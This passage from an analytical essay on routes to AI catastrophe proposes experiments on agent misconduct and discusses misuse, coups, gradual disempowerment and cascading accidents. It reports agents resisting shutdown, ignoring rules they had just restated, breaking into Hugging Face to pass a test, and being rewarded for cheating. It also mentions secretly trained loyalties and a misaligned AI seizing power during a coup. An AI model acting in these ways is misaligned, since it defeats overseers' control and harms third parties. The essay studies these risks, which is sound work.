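If poor instructions are the main cause, clear ones should prevent the behaviour even in situations that developers haven't tested. Clear instructions did prevent it in most of the shutdown trials, but many agents in the Hugging Face attack understood the limits and ignored them. It would help to know how often agents break a rule they have just restated correctly.

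Researchers could test for role-play by keeping the incentives the same and changing the story. They might replace the emails about an affair with a dull scheduling conflict that gives the agent an equally useful way to avoid shutdown. If the misconduct disappears, the story probably prompted it. If it continues through many such changes, the agent is responding to the incentive.

A third experiment would leave agents with no task to complete. As LeCun said of the coffee robot, an agent that has finished its work has no reason to stay on. If such agents still resisted shutdown, or gathered credentials they had no use for, that would be evidence of a more general drive. So far, the DeepMind results suggest there is no such drive, at least for resisting shutdown.

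Researchers could also test directly whether rewards produce the persistence by training two copies of a model, only one of them on impossible tasks that reward successful cheating, and comparing the copies on new tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances.

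Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others. The agents in July broke into a company to pass a test. This makes it more plausible that a trained system will pursue an unintended goal at other people's expense, which is one premise of the argument that people will lose control to AI. It is little evidence of whether such a system would harm people to keep its goal, or could defeat serious attempts to stop it.

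The investigators could not try any of these experiments on the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed from the published report some details of how it had trained the model.

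## How AI could cause catastrophe without goals of its own

Some danger would remain even if the critics are right and AI systems pursue only what people tell them to. An agent would stop when its operator told it to, and nothing like the break-in at Hugging Face would happen again. But people would still choose the instructions, and millions of them would be giving instructions at once.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that developers could reach superhuman ability by building many separate services, each of which does a limited task and then stops, instead of one agent that does everything. In drug development, for example, one service could search the literature, another could suggest molecules, and people could decide what to test. Services could also do the research that improves other services, so his proposal doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

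Drexler's design would remove much of the reason to expect power-seeking, because each service's task soon ends. But the design works only if people keep the services separate. A company could easily connect a planning service to one that runs commands, and the result would be much like today's agents. The design also does nothing about harmful requests, such as asking a service that suggests molecules for medicines to suggest poisons.

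### Helping someone build a weapon

An obedient system could help a murderer. For this to end in catastrophe, someone has to want mass deaths, get correct advice from the system, turn the advice into a working weapon, and use it before anyone intervenes. Because obedience to users doesn't protect against this, the system has to refuse some of their requests, and its makers have to train it to recognise which ones.

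Biological weapons are a particular concern because a virus can spread by itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

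The models made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people who had access to them completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who didn't. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

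This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models also got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than people without the models. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied.

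The trial also provides little evidence about experts or newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-resourced group can hire people who already know how to grow cells, so the difficulty that stopped most of the novices would matter less to it.

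Lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle to this route, and better models could reduce it. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could, and that intent and skill are unrelated. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave the skill to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

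A machine docile enough to be kept under control, as Good hoped for, can still be used to do harm by the person giving it orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. If AI can do their work, and obeys one leader instead of the law, that leader no longer needs their cooperation.

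Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If AI systems that each obey 99.9% of the time replace them, the chance rises to 98%. Real commanders influence each other, so the 1% is too low, but a plotter still has to worry that any one of them might refuse.

Copies of one model would behave even more alike. If its makers trained it well to refuse illegal orders, all the copies would probably refuse, which might be a better safeguard than 20 officers. But anyone who secretly trained the model to be loyal to them would control all 20 copies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about such hidden loyalties and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Concentrated power was also one of the most common worries among the researchers Field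 and colleagues interviewed.

The evidence for this route is mostly historical. Coups have failed because soldiers refused to join them, and even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police. No AI system can yet replace an army or a civil service, so automation is the weakest part of this route for now. The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters couldn't easily use people to control the AI during the coup, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take power for itself. If machines want nothing, as the critics believe, the plotters wouldn't face this obstacle.

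### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

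AI could gradually end companies' and governments' dependence on people. As it becomes cheaper and better than people at more jobs, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Wages become a smaller share of income, and governments rely more on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use the state to protect themselves. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

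Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large while their share falls to 6%. Their total income would not change, but they would have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI to lost jobs and poverty. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in wide use, by making sure people's needs are met.

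States that depend on oil revenue provide some of the best evidence for the argument. Governments with oil money need less from taxpayers and have often been less responsive to their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. This suggests that such institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes, though Norway's government still needs its people in many other ways.

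Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in this account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the decline worse, and neglect how people react to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can cause a panic that ruins it. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their power could oppose it in large numbers long before it does. Jedlička calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity".

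He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth, but the opposition could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat much of the resistance, because countries and companies that hold back would fall behind. A strike is powerful only while employers need workers, so people have the most influence early on, when the decline is hardest to see. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people would not use that influence in time.

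### Accidents among systems that do as they are told

AI systems can also cause harm together even when each one follows its instructions. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a book about flies. Seller A's software set its price at 0.998 times seller B's, and seller B's software set its price at 1.27 times seller A's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Seller B's price passed $23 million before it came back down.

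Nobody was hurt, because a price is easy to correct and nobody had to buy the book. A similar accident could become a catastrophe only if the systems controlled something vital, the error spread faster than people could intervene, and the backups also failed.

Armed forces could meet these conditions. If two countries each instructed an AI system to raise the alert level whenever the other side did, a false alarm could take both to the brink of war in seconds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov helped persuade his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had broken out, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. An AI system that simply carried out the captain's orders would have launched it.

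Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures could happen together if essential institutions rely on the same models. Suppose ten power companies each have a 1% chance of a serious control failure in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰ if the failures are independent, but 1% if a fault in one shared model causes all of them.

The weakest step in this route is that people have to give such systems control without adequate limits. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far, which gives people time to find out what went wrong. A similar delay could prevent many accidents between AI systems. But the side that adds a delay may lose to a faster rival, so competition discourages delays, particularly in war.

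### The dangers of speed

An intelligence explosion would make all these problems harder to manage, even if every machine obeyed. Ord thinks it would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them. AI would advance faster than safety researchers could study it, companies could deliberate about it, or the public could understand it.

Suppose a law takes two years to draft and pass. If AI's ability doubles every year, AI will be four times as capable by the time the law takes effect. If its ability doubles every two months, it will be about 4,000 times as capable, and the law may address problems that no longer matter.

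MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

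If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But faster technological progress doesn't make people think faster, and parliaments and courts still work at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, since it would bring new medicines sooner, and AI could help with safety research and advise governments. But some problems need to be dealt with before better AI arrives. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Faster progress also widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, which Ord thinks would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

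Technology may advance dangerously fast even without an intelligence explosion. In a forum summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they expect very rapid technological development once AI can replace human researchers, perhaps a century's worth in a decade. They expect this even if AI doesn't speed up its own improvement and computing power soon stops growing, because total AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour and could multiply the world's research effort. Bottlenecks such as slow experiments could keep the speed-up below tenfold, as they could also limit an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields such as drug development.

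### Whether these are ordinary dangers of technology

A critic could reply that these dangers are familiar. Chemists made poison gas, dictators used radio, machines replaced weavers, and aircraft crashed. People adapted each time, through treaties, laws, new jobs or better engineering, and they could adapt to AI in the same way.

The reply works best for accidents and misuse. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash while other aircraft kept flying. People can do the same with AI if early failures are small and there is time to fix the cause of each one before the next failure. Both conditions are harder to meet if many institutions rely on one model or much more capable systems arrive every few months.

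The comparison with past technology works less well for the loss of power. Past machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly every job as well as a person, there may be few jobs left to move to. People also won many of their rights partly because employers needed their labour and governments needed them as soldiers. If AI removed that need, it would weaken the means by which people have adapted to new technology before. So whether the danger is ordinary depends largely on whether AI remains a tool for some jobs or replaces people in almost all of them.

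### Which harms could be permanent

Even a disaster that killed billions might leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and conditions, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. Neither the trial of novices nor the example of the booksellers comes close to showing that. A pandemic or a nuclear war could still be the worst event in history, even if some people survived it.

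Loss of power could more plausibly be permanent. Dictators die, their guards change sides, and their subjects rebel. An obedient AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, and it would not change sides. Gradual disempowerment could also become permanent, because people would have little to bargain with once institutions could run without them. It might remain reversible for a long time if people kept the legal right and the practical ability to replace the systems they relied on.

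| Route | What could make it permanent | What an intelligence explosion would change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A weapon that leaves nobody able to rebuild | Weapons might spread before defences were ready |
| Seizure of power | AI forces that stay loyal after the ruler's death | One group could gain an overwhelming lead |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that can run without people | Decades of decline could take a few years |
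| Accidents | A war or collapse too severe for recovery | People would have less time to intervene |

None of these routes strictly requires an intelligence explosion. A seizure of power by a company depends on one the most, because the company would probably need a huge technological lead to overpower a government. A head of state who already commands an army would need only AI that could replace soldiers and officials. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. If they are right, a sudden leap by one company is less likely for now, but misuse, accidents and gradual disempowerment could happen at the current pace of progress.
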